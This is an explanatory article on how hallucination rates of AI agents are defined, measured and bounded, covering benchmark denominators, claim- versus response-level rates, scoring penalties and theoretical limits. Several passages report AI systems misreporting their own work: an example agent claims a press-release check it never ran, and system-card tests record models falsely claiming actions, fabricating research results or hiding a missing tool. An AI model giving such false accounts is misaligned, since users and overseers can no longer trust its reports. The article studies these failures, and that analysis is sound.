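# Hallucination rates of frontier AI models working as agents: how low they can go, for which tasks, and how to measure them

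## What does it mean to say that an AI agent almost never hallucinates?

A hallucination is false or unsupported content that a language model presents as fact or as work it has done, such as an invented court case or a report of a software test that never ran. Language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies now run many of them as agents, which search the web, query databases and execute code before they answer, often with instructions to check their own output. Whether an agent's hallucination rate can get close to zero depends partly on what the rate measures.

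Published hallucination rates for a single model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, differ by a factor of more than fifty because they measure different things. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured a rate of 51% on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gave the model web search and 230 tasks drawn from real financial requests, and found a hallucination in 0.9% of its responses.

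### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. Training on a very large body of text sets the network's parameters, billions of numbers that stay fixed afterwards. To answer a question, the model produces one fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

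A model answering from memory generates a probable continuation of the text, with no list of facts to consult. The training text named the capital of France so often that the right answer is by far the most probable one. For the 2019 revenue of a small company, the same process still produces a plausible-looking number, but it may be wrong. Developers train models to say they don't know in such cases, with mixed success. The 51% means that when Astra did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time. Artificial Analysis put the rate at 92% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

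An agent is a language model that works in steps, choosing an action and reading the result before it continues. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. The harness gives the model instructions and a set of tools, runs those tools, and controls how much of the results and earlier work the model sees.

A tool call is a request that names a tool and gives its input, in a fixed format the harness can recognise. When the model writes a search call, for example, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text the model continues from. The trace is the full record of these calls and results.

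The choice of harness can greatly change a model's results. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra scored 63% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can find its way through unfamiliar environments. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the more powerful harness keeps the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. These are success scores, not hallucination rates, but they are a reason to attribute any percentage to the model and harness together.

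### One job, step by step

Suppose someone asks an agent how much the revenue of Norvane Instruments, an invented company, grew in 2025. The trace might look like this.

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search: "Norvane Instruments revenue 2025" | Links to the 2025 annual report and to a January news story on preliminary results |
| 2 | open: 2025 annual report, income statement | Product revenue 2025: $455.0 million. Total revenue 2025: $482.6 million. Total revenue 2024: $431.3 million |
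| 3 | calculate: (482.6 − 431.3) / 431.3 | 0.1189 |

The agent then writes: "Revenue grew 11.9% in 2025, from $431.3 million to $482.6 million, mainly because of new orders in Asia. I checked these figures against the company's press release."

The growth figure is right, but the agent could have got it wrong in several ways. One search result was a news story that gave preliminary 2025 revenue of $476.0 million, which the company later revised. An agent that used the story instead of the annual report would calculate growth of 10.4%, and it could cite a real page for the figure. That answer would be grounded, meaning that a source the system read supports it, but false. Zhou and colleagues do not count an error that an agent takes from its source as a hallucination, although it matters just as much to someone relying on the number.

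The agent can open the right document and still misread it. If it compares product revenue for 2025 with total revenue for 2024, it gets growth of 5.5%, which contradicts the correct figure in the trace. The model Kimi K3 made this kind of error in a financial task. It retrieved a report that shares in the toy company Pop Mart had fallen 18% since the start of the year, then wrote that they had risen 16.6%.

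Tools help most with the arithmetic, since a calculator divides correctly. But the model chooses what to calculate. If it divides the increase by the 2025 revenue instead of the 2024 revenue, the calculator returns 10.6%, and nothing in the output indicates a mistake.

The remark about orders in Asia has no source in the trace. The model may have drawn on a training article about an earlier year, or it may have added a reason because sentences about growth often include one. The remark may also be true. In *AgenticFinBench*, 14.78% of Astra's claims were true but absent from its trace, while 0.03% were false and absent from it. Counting every unsupported claim as a hallucination would therefore give a far higher rate for the same answers than counting only the false ones.

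In its last sentence, the agent reports a check that it never made. The trace contains no call that opens a press release. A reader who has only the answer cannot detect this error, even by researching Norvane, because the error concerns the agent's own work.

Developers test for false reports of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety-testing document released with the model, describes a set of coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into claiming actions or checks it never performed. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements in its final reports four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally require a web search but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final answer in 77.8% of cases, and Astra in 1.6%.

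### What "near zero" leaves open

Nobody could test the claim that an agent with tools and an instruction to verify its work has a hallucination rate near zero, because the claim in that form leaves too much unstated.

The claim that an agent almost never hallucinates doesn't specify the tasks, and the error rate depends on them. One of OpenAI's tests uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, and OpenAI warns readers to expect much higher error rates on these than in ordinary use. A test of easy lookups would understate the ordinary rate. Tasks also differ in how easily the results can be checked. A short program can compare Norvane's 11.9% with the filing, but no such program exists for checking an explanation of why revenue grew, where the evidence is scattered and informed people may disagree. This difference is the main reason to suspect that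 agents can reach a near-zero rate only on narrow tasks whose output can be checked by something outside the model.

The claim also doesn't define a hallucination. The 4.2% in OpenAI's launch post comes from a table of alignment results, and the post does not describe the test behind it. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI writes that in one evaluation Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. The table gives 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about three times 4.2%, so the benchmark probably measures false statements a model makes about its own capabilities. If so, the 4.2% is very weak evidence of how often Astra hallucinates revenue figures.

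The hallucination rate also depends on whether it is measured as a share of responses or of claims. Astra's responses to the financial tasks contained 32 factual claims on average. Its rate was 0.9% of responses and 0.03% of claims, and a company could truthfully advertise either figure.

An agent can also lower its hallucination rate by answering fewer requests. Artificial Analysis (2025) designed its *AA-Omniscience* test to penalize wrong answers, arguing that models otherwise have an incentive to attempt every question. But a low rate of wrong guesses does not make a system useful. The lowest hallucination rate on the test's leaderboard, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Given how the test calculates its rate, MiniCPM5-1B must have declined nearly every question it could not answer, and a model of that size can answer few hard ones. A hallucination rate should therefore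 be reported with coverage, the share of requests that the system answers.

Finally, the evidence is limited. Astra's 0.9% is two responses out of 230, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 2.2%. The study is good evidence that the rate on such tasks is low, but it cannot settle whether the rate is below 1% and has almost no bearing on whether it is below 0.1%. Outsiders cannot calculate a confidence interval for the 4.2% figure because the system card omits the number of test items, two Stanford researchers told Forlini. That figure also dropped to 2% for a time after the launch before OpenAI restored it.

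A claim of "near zero" hallucination can be tested once it is given a number. Three round thresholds cover most of the uses people have in mind. Each is the share of responses that contain at least one hallucination.

| Threshold | False responses per 10,000 | Chance that 100 steps in a row are free of hallucination | Work for which it could be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | Drafts and research leads that a person checks before use |
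| 0.1% | 10 | 90% | Customer replies and data entry that staff check by sample |
| 0.01% | 1 | 99% | Payments, medical doses and other actions that nobody reviews first |

The third column counts each step as one response and assumes that errors are independent and that no later step corrects them. Neither assumption fully holds in real jobs, but the column shows why long jobs need a much lower rate than single questions do. At 1% per step, most 100-step jobs would contain at least one false statement.

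The threshold an agent meets can also affect how carefully people check its answers. An analyst who asks an agent 20 questions every working day would get a false response about once a week at 1%, once in ten weeks at 0.1%, and once in two years at 0.01%. Finding an error every week gives the analyst a reason to keep checking. After a year without finding one, the analyst may well have stopped, so the rare error that remains is more likely to go unnoticed.

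None of the thresholds depends on how much an error matters. In a system that pays invoices, one wrong account number can do more damage than a hundred wrong dates in the cover letters. A buyer would do better to set the 0.01% threshold for the account number and the amount, which a program can check against the supplier's records, and accept a looser threshold for the letter.

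## What counts as a hallucination, and out of what total?

Evaluators calculate a hallucination rate by dividing the number of hallucinations by a total, but they disagree about what to count in each. They use at least five partly overlapping definitions of a hallucination, so the same sentence can be a hallucination under one definition but not another.

### Five definitions

The most familiar definition covers statements that are false about the world. Artificial Analysis applies it in AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 short questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The model answers without tools, and a second model compares each reply with a reference answer. For example, one question is about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so 28.0 is incorrect, while 25 is partially correct because it is accurate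 but less exact than the question required. Longer answers need another procedure, since no reference answer covers everything they might contain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card for revised ChatGPT models, describes a grading model with web access that searches each response for factual errors.

Other evaluators check whether a supplied document supports the statement. Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, runs a leaderboard of this kind. It counts information in a model's summary that the source text does not contain, according to The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals*. If an agent summarises the annual report of Norvane Instruments, the invented company from the earlier example, and adds from memory that the head office is in Leeds, the addition counts as a hallucination even if it is true. Models do well on such tests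 because they have the text to work from. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports a rate of 1.4% for GPT-5 on Vectara's test. Artificial Analysis measured 81% on AA-Omniscience, where the model had to answer from memory, although the two tests also divide by different totals.

A citation can be wrong even when the sentence it is attached to is correct. The source may not exist, or it may not contain what the agent attributes to it. For example, an agent might take Norvane's correct revenue from the annual report but cite a news story that gives a different figure. Lawyers and academics have the most reason to count these errors, because their readers use the references.

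A narrower definition requires a statement to be both unsupported and false. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou et al.) used this definition, with a two-stage audit that checked for support in the trace and then for evidence elsewhere. Because the rate counts only statements that meet both conditions, it can't exceed the rate of unsupported statements or the rate of false ones.

Finally, an agent can report an action or a result that never happened. According to R&D World, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 acknowledges instances of the model "fabricating research results". OpenAI also uses the term "capability hallucination" for a model's misleading claims about its own abilities. A grader has to check such statements against the trace or the list of tools the harness supplied.

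Suppose an agent researching Norvane has opened the annual report, which gives 2025 revenue of $482.6 million, and the January news story, which gave a preliminary figure of $476.0 million. Five sentences from its answer would score as follows.

| Statement | False | No support in the trace | Citation fails | False and no support in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Revenue was $476.0 million", citing the news story | Yes | No | No | No |
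| "Revenue was $482.6 million", citing the news story | No | No | Yes | No |
| "The head office is in Leeds", true and recalled from training | No | Yes | No citation | No |
| "Norvane opened a factory in Ohio in 2025", invented | Yes | Yes | No citation | Yes |
| "I checked these figures against the press release", with no such check | Yes | Yes | No citation | Yes |

The $476.0 million figure from the earlier example is grounded but false. An evaluator checking whether the model invents things can reasonably let it pass, but an analyst who relies on it would be misled even if the model almost never invented anything. A claim about reliability therefore needs the count of all false statements, whatever their origin. The count of unsupported statements is mainly useful for finding out what went wrong.

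Reasoning errors cause a similar dispute. An agent that divides Norvane's revenue increase by the wrong year, and reports 10.6% growth instead of 11.9%, has invented no data. Some people would call this a miscalculation and reserve "hallucination" for made-up content. Grading often doesn't separate the two, because a grader with a reference answer marks 10.6% wrong regardless of how the model got there. That seems right for measuring reliability, but developers should record the cause separately, because better search won't fix a wrong formula. Faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number will usually pass, unless the agent includes the faulty step in its answer.

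### One set of answers, three rates

Take an invented set of 100 questions. An agent answers 70 correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on the other 18.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate | What the rate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12 / 100 | 12% | How often a request produces a false answer |
| Attempted questions | 12 / 82 | 14.6% | How often an answer is false, once the agent gives one |
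| Questions not answered correctly | 12 / 30 | 40% | How often the agent answers wrongly when it does not have the right answer |

Someone planning a workload needs the 12% to estimate how many false answers to expect from a given number of requests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports a figure of this kind. The model was tested on questions in 12 languages, taken from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. It answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly, the lowest rate of the models compared.

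A reader who already has an answer from the agent needs the 14.6% rate. The 18 abstentions don't apply to this reader, and including them in the total makes the agent's answers look more reliable than they are.

The 40% is the share of questions the agent answered wrongly out of those it either answered wrongly or declined to answer, and it can mislead badly as a measure of reliability. A model that gets 97 questions right and 3 wrong, with no abstentions, has a rate of 100%. A model that gets 10 right and 9 wrong, and abstains on 81, has a rate of 10%, although it gave three times as many false answers.

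But the 40% has an advantage over the other two figures because easy questions don't lower it. Removing 20 questions that the agent answered correctly raises the share of all questions it gets wrong from 12% to 15%, and the share of attempts it gets wrong from 14.6% to 19.4%. The 40% stays the same because its total doesn't include correct answers. The other two figures depend on the mix of easy and hard questions, so they can change even when the agent doesn't.

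All three rates fall if the agent becomes more cautious. Suppose it declines 20 questions it used to answer, 10 correctly and 10 incorrectly. It then gets 60 right and 2 wrong and abstains on 38, so the rates drop to 2%, 3.2% and 5%. Its coverage also drops, from 82% to 62%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

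AA-Omniscience uses the last of those denominators, with an extra category for partial answers. Write c for correct answers, p for partially correct ones, i for incorrect ones and a for abstentions. Artificial Analysis defines

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

and combines right and wrong answers in a single index, now called the net score:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100 and abstentions count as zero. The invented agent scores 70 − 12 = 58. Its cautious version also scores 58 (60 − 2), because its extra abstentions replaced equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The score therefore treats the two as equal, although the difference in their wrong answers would matter to a hospital.

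A model that abstained on every question would score zero. That would have put it fourth of the 36 models in the original November 2025 test, because only three scored above zero. Artificial Analysis accepted this as a limitation and noted that no model came close to abstaining throughout. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, does not penalize wrong answers, so a model can lead on it and still have a poor net score. In the original test, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81% means it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, for a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. The models guessed even though they were instructed to answer only if confident.

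The same thing has happened since with models that know more. GPT-5.5 later had the highest accuracy, 57%, according to Artificial Analysis, while Developments Today's *A stronger model with an old problem still attached* reported its hallucination rate as 86%. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which drops questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. As of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score, 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%.

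The formulas let us calculate the missing figures from the published ones. The table below gives these calculated values as approximate.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (original test) | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| GPT-5.5 (original test) | 57% | about 37% | 86% | about 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (version 1.1) | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
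| Gemini 4 Carbon (version 1.1) | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gives more than four times as many false answers. The table also shows that the hallucination rate alone reveals little. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the rate rose even though the share of questions answered falsely fell by about 12 percentage points.

The lowest hallucination rate in version 1.1 is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon and then Cohere's Command A+ with 14%. The very small MiniCPM5-1B's rate of 1% is from the previous version. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so its net score is at most 46. Given its 4% hallucination rate, it therefore answers fewer than half the questions correctly and gives a false answer to between 2% and 4% of all questions. That is impressive for a model working from memory on questions chosen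 to be hard, but it is still above 1%, the loosest of the three thresholds.

An agent could look up most of the answers, so none of these figures predicts how well it would perform, but they do bear on how it will use its tools. Artificial Analysis argues that a model that misjudges its own knowledge may run unnecessary searches and skip ones it needs. The company suggests that a model such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%, may therefore suit work with tools.

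### From claims to responses

Each AA-Omniscience question has one short fact as its answer, so a response is nearly the same thing as a claim. A research report from an agent may contain dozens of claims, in which case the claim-level and response-level hallucination rates differ.

Let p now stand for the probability that a single claim is false, and n for the number of claims in a response. Each claim is free of error with probability 1 − p. If errors are independent, all n claims are free of error with probability (1 − p)^n, and the response contains at least one error with probability

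1 − (1 − p)^n

At an error rate of 0.5% per claim, a response with 5 claims has a 2.5% chance of containing an error. With 40 claims the chance is about 18%, and with 200 it is 63%.

Errors are rarely fully independent, and clustering lowers the share of responses that contain one. Consider 1,000 responses of 40 claims each, with 200 false claims in total. If the errors were independent, about 182 responses would contain at least one. If false claims instead come in groups of four, because an agent that misreads one table writes four sentences from it, the same 200 affect only about 50 responses, or 5%. When all responses contain n claims and a fraction p of all claims is false, the response-level rate lies between p (here 0.5%), if every claim in the affected responses is false, and n × p (here 20%), if no response has more than one error.

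Astra's results in *AgenticFinBench* fit the formula. Based on the claim-level error rate, it predicts errors in about 1% of responses, close to the 0.9% that Zhou and colleagues found. But only two responses contained errors, too few to show whether errors cluster.

The formula can also be solved for the per-claim accuracy needed to meet a near-zero target. If errors are independent, at most about one claim in 4,000 can be false for 40-claim responses to contain an error only 1% of the time. For a target of 0.1%, the limit is about one in 40,000.

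The formula also shows why an agent that writes less is less likely to make an error in a given response, even if its claims are no more accurate. If a response is cut from 40 claims to 22 and the error rate stays at 0.5% per claim, the chance that it contains an error falls from 18% to about 10%. The reader gets fewer errors but also less information.

OpenAI's newer models may show this effect. On HealthBench, which grades health conversations against criteria written by physicians, GPT-6 Sol's answers averaged 977 characters, against 1,764 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score fell from 57.0 to 53.2 even after an adjustment for length, and OpenAI links the drop to details missing from the shorter answers. The same system card reports that GPT-6 Sol makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. That test counts the responses that contain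 at least one error. If GPT-6 Sol's answers were equally brief on that test, some of the improvement could come from saying less, and only an error rate per claim would show how much.

Claim-level rates have the opposite weakness, since padding lowers them. An answer with one false claim among 40 has a rate of 2.5%. Adding 40 obvious truths halves that rate without correcting the false claim. The rate also depends on how the grader splits sentences into claims. "Norvane, which two engineers founded in Leeds in 1987, makes pressure sensors" can count as one claim or four. If only the year is wrong, the sentence's rate is 100% when counted as one claim and 25% when counted as four.

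### A wrong initial and a wrong dose

Each rate so far gives every error the same weight, so writing "John B. Smith" instead of "John A. Smith" counts as much as writing 50 milligrams instead of 5. One remedy is to weight errors by the harm they could do, but comparisons between systems then depend on the weights. Suppose that in 1,000 responses, one system gets ten initials wrong and another gets two doses wrong. The second system scores ten times worse if a dose error counts as much as fifty wrong initials, but the two systems tie if it counts as much as five. Reporting minor and serious errors separately avoids this problem and lets readers apply their own weights.

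Severity also depends on how the answer is used. A wrong initial is trivial in a thank-you note, but in a background check it could attach one man's criminal record to another man. A grader who sees only the text cannot always tell how it will be used.

Scoring weights affect when an agent should answer. Say a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. An agent with probability q of being right can expect q − k(1 − q) points from answering, which is positive only if q is greater than k / (k + 1). AA-Omniscience sets k at 1, so a model can expect to gain by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong. That rule is sensible for a quiz, but if a wrong dose does 999 times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should answer only when it is more than 99.9% sure.

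Some evaluators reject any work that contains a sufficiently serious hallucination. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, worked with Artificial Analysis on a test of 120 legal tasks in which three judges grade each piece of work. A document that contains a "material" hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

OpenAI has changed its approach between system cards. In 2025 it published the share of incorrect claims and the share of responses with at least one major error. Aigazine lists both figures for three models.

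| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If errors were independent and all major, these pairs would imply responses of only six or seven claims. Responses to factual questions are often longer, so either the false claims clustered in some responses or many were too minor to count in the right-hand column. We can't tell which from the two percentages.

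The size of an improvement also depends on the measure. According to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's, a drop of 26%, but the share of responses with a major error fell by 44%. Because the 9.6% is a share of claims, the share of responses with an error can be much higher. If each response made ten independent claims, nearly two in three responses would contain an error.

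By August 2026 OpenAI was counting responses with any factual error, major or minor. An unchanged model could therefore appear to have become worse, so figures from that card cannot continue the series in the table. OpenAI accounts for severity in the card through its choice of questions. One of the three prompt sets consists of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Luna's factual error rate was more than 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on that set, and about 30% lower on the other two. Grouping questions by topic is a rough substitute for grading the errors, since an answer about a drug can give the right dose but the wrong year of approval.

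Relative improvements such as "60% fewer errors" don't show the actual error rate, and they can be unstable. Forlini reported that OpenAI temporarily listed Astra's rate on its internal hallucination benchmark as 2% instead of 4.2%, and during that time also lowered the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. With those figures, Sol's rate was nearly five times Astra's instead of about three times.

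For Astra, OpenAI measured both whether an answer contains any error and whether the model repeats the specific mistake a user had flagged in an earlier model's answer. The second measure gives some indication of severity, because the user cared enough about the mistake to report it. But users can flag only the errors they notice, and they are more likely to notice a misspelled name than a wrong dose that looks plausible.

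## Does theory rule out a rate of zero?

No known theorem rules out a hallucination rate of zero for every system. The results that people summarize as "hallucination is inevitable" apply mainly when a model can use only its training data and must answer. A system that may abstain can always avoid errors, but theory then limits how many questions it can answer.

### Facts that appear only once

The best-known result links hallucination to calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) extends this idea to models that generate text. By its definition, a model is calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with probability z also make up, on average, a share z of real text. Pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text,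 pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards matching the text's statistics.

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts, such as somebody's birthday, or what they ate for lunch, where and when. The other assumptions favor the model: every training statement is true, each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and no prompts are misleading. But the training data doesn't show which of the statements missing from it are true.

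Suppose a model's training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. An estimator devised by Alan Turing predicts that about the same share, 20%, of further statements from the same source will give birthdays missing from the training text. A calibrated model has to reproduce that share, so about 20% of the birthdays it generates are also missing from the training text. It can only guess these dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so about 19.9% of its birthday statements are false.

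The published bound is looser than this reasoning suggests. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training text,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The third term is tiny for lunches, because a report of a lunch can be false in an enormous number of ways. A birthday can be false in only 364 ways, so the term comes to 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound drops below zero. The birthday example needs a later theorem from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which also allows for prompts and for training text that contains "I don't know". For the 100 million statements above, it gives a rate of at least 18%, less any miscalibration.

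That figure is a share of statements about birthdays, not of everything a model writes. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about arithmetic or about facts that appear many times in training. References to published articles usually appear many times, so invented references must have some other cause, such as a model too small to store all the real ones. Kalai and Vempala also warned against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Further training after pretraining reduces hallucination but makes models less calibrated. All commercial models have had such training, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly.

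However, giving up calibration isn't enough by itself to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use "innovation" to mean the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under the main assumptions of the 2023 theorem, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, calibrated or not, and more training text doesn't change that. A model that never innovates doesn't hallucinate, because it only repeats true statements from its training data.

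The theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for a stranger's birthday recalled from memory. It fails for 3,817 × 26, because the answer follows from the rules of arithmetic even if it appears nowhere in the training text. It also fails for the birthday once an agent opens a register of births that lists the true date. The theorem therefore does not establish how low the rate can go for an agent with good sources.

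### Judging and generating

Kalai and colleagues derived the birthday result from a more general one, which connects the errors a model generates with the errors it would make as a judge. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. Build a test in which half the statements come from real text, which is assumed to be free of errors, and half are random picks from E. Then use the model as the judge, counting a statement as valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E. If err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of test statements it misjudges ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), then

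err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's output that lie above the 1/|E| threshold.

The proof adds up two kinds of misjudgment:

- When the judge accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. If the judge accepts 5% of all false statements, these alone make up at least 5% of the model's output.
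- When the judge rejects a valid statement, some real text lies below the threshold. A calibrated model puts an equal share of its own output there. Valid statements can fill at most |V|/|E| of that share, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and false statements fill the rest.

The factor of two arises because each kind of misjudgment affects only half of the test. If a fifth of the test consists of birthdays the model has never seen, the judge can do no better than chance on those and gets half of them wrong, which is 10% of the whole test. Doubling that gives the 20% from before.

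The inequality also covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out and found the single D. A better model was enough to fix this error, but better reasoning can't reveal a birthday that was never recorded.

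A model that makes no errors also satisfies the inequality if its δ is large enough. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because when δ is large, rescaling some of the model's probabilities can lower its training loss. Later training optimizes for other objectives, and the theorem does not guarantee that δ stays small after it.

### When guessing pays

Developers could in principle use that later training to teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that popular tests discourage developers from doing so. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

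*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the effect. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, so choosing by accuracy would have favored the less reliable model. The example doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in current models comes from evaluating them by accuracy. Some leaderboards, such as AA-Omniscience, now subtract points for wrong answers.

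The proposed remedy is to print a confidence threshold t in each question and to charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the earlier scoring rule with the penalty k set to t/(1 − t), so a model with probability q of being right can expect a score of

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

Answering therefore pays only when q is greater than the printed threshold.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at q = 60% | At q = 80% | At q = 95% |
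|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer at a threshold of 75% and abstain at 90%. At a threshold of zero, which is ordinary accuracy grading, it should always answer. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2. That is a misprint for 3, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how open models respond to such rules, points out.)

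In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They stated the rule as a reward for abstaining, which creates the same incentive. If "I don't know" earns 75% of a point, guessing raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still far too little. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question.

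The same researchers then had the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This simple safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. Under the printed rule, however, it raised the score at every threshold. At a threshold of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the model instead used its second attempt to choose the better answer.

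A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain when unsure, but the model's confidence still has to match its accuracy. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about an equivalent rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Overconfidence does more damage as the threshold t rises. If scores are scaled so that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer at t = 99.9% loses 999. A model that is 99.9% confident but right only 99% of the time then loses an average of nine points per answer.

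Tools don't remove the incentive to guess either, because accuracy grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It applies a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, so answering scores better than abstaining, on average, only when confidence is above 80%. It doesn't tell the products about the penalty, so the score reflects how readily they abstain by default.

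### Wrong on infinitely many questions

A different line of argument uses the theory of computation. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the correct one, given by a "ground truth" function that assigns one right answer to every possible input. They then construct a ground truth that defeats every model on a list. The method, called diagonalization, goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor. With three models and three questions it looks like this:

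| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Ground truth | no | yes | no |

The ground truth reverses each answer on the diagonal, so Model 1 is wrong on the first question, Model 2 on the second and Model 3 on the third. The list can be infinitely long and include every model at every stage of its training. If answers can be any text instead of just yes or no, the right answer to question 50 can differ from the answers of all of the first 50 models, the right answer to question 51 from those of the first 51, and so on. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions.

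Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the stronger claim that hallucination-free models are "mathematically impossible", even when a second model corrects the first.

But the right answers in the proof are constructed to contradict the models, and the proof doesn't show that anyone would ever ask a question the models get wrong. Those answers are also computable, so some program outside the list of models answers every question correctly. The paper does name real tasks that a model with limited computing time must fail, such as listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. At n = 100 there are about 10^30 strings, more than any computer could print, but a system could decline the task.

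A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error. Suppose people ask the first question on an infinite list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and each later question half as often as the one before. A model that answers only the first 20 correctly then has an error rate of 1/2^20, or about one in a million.

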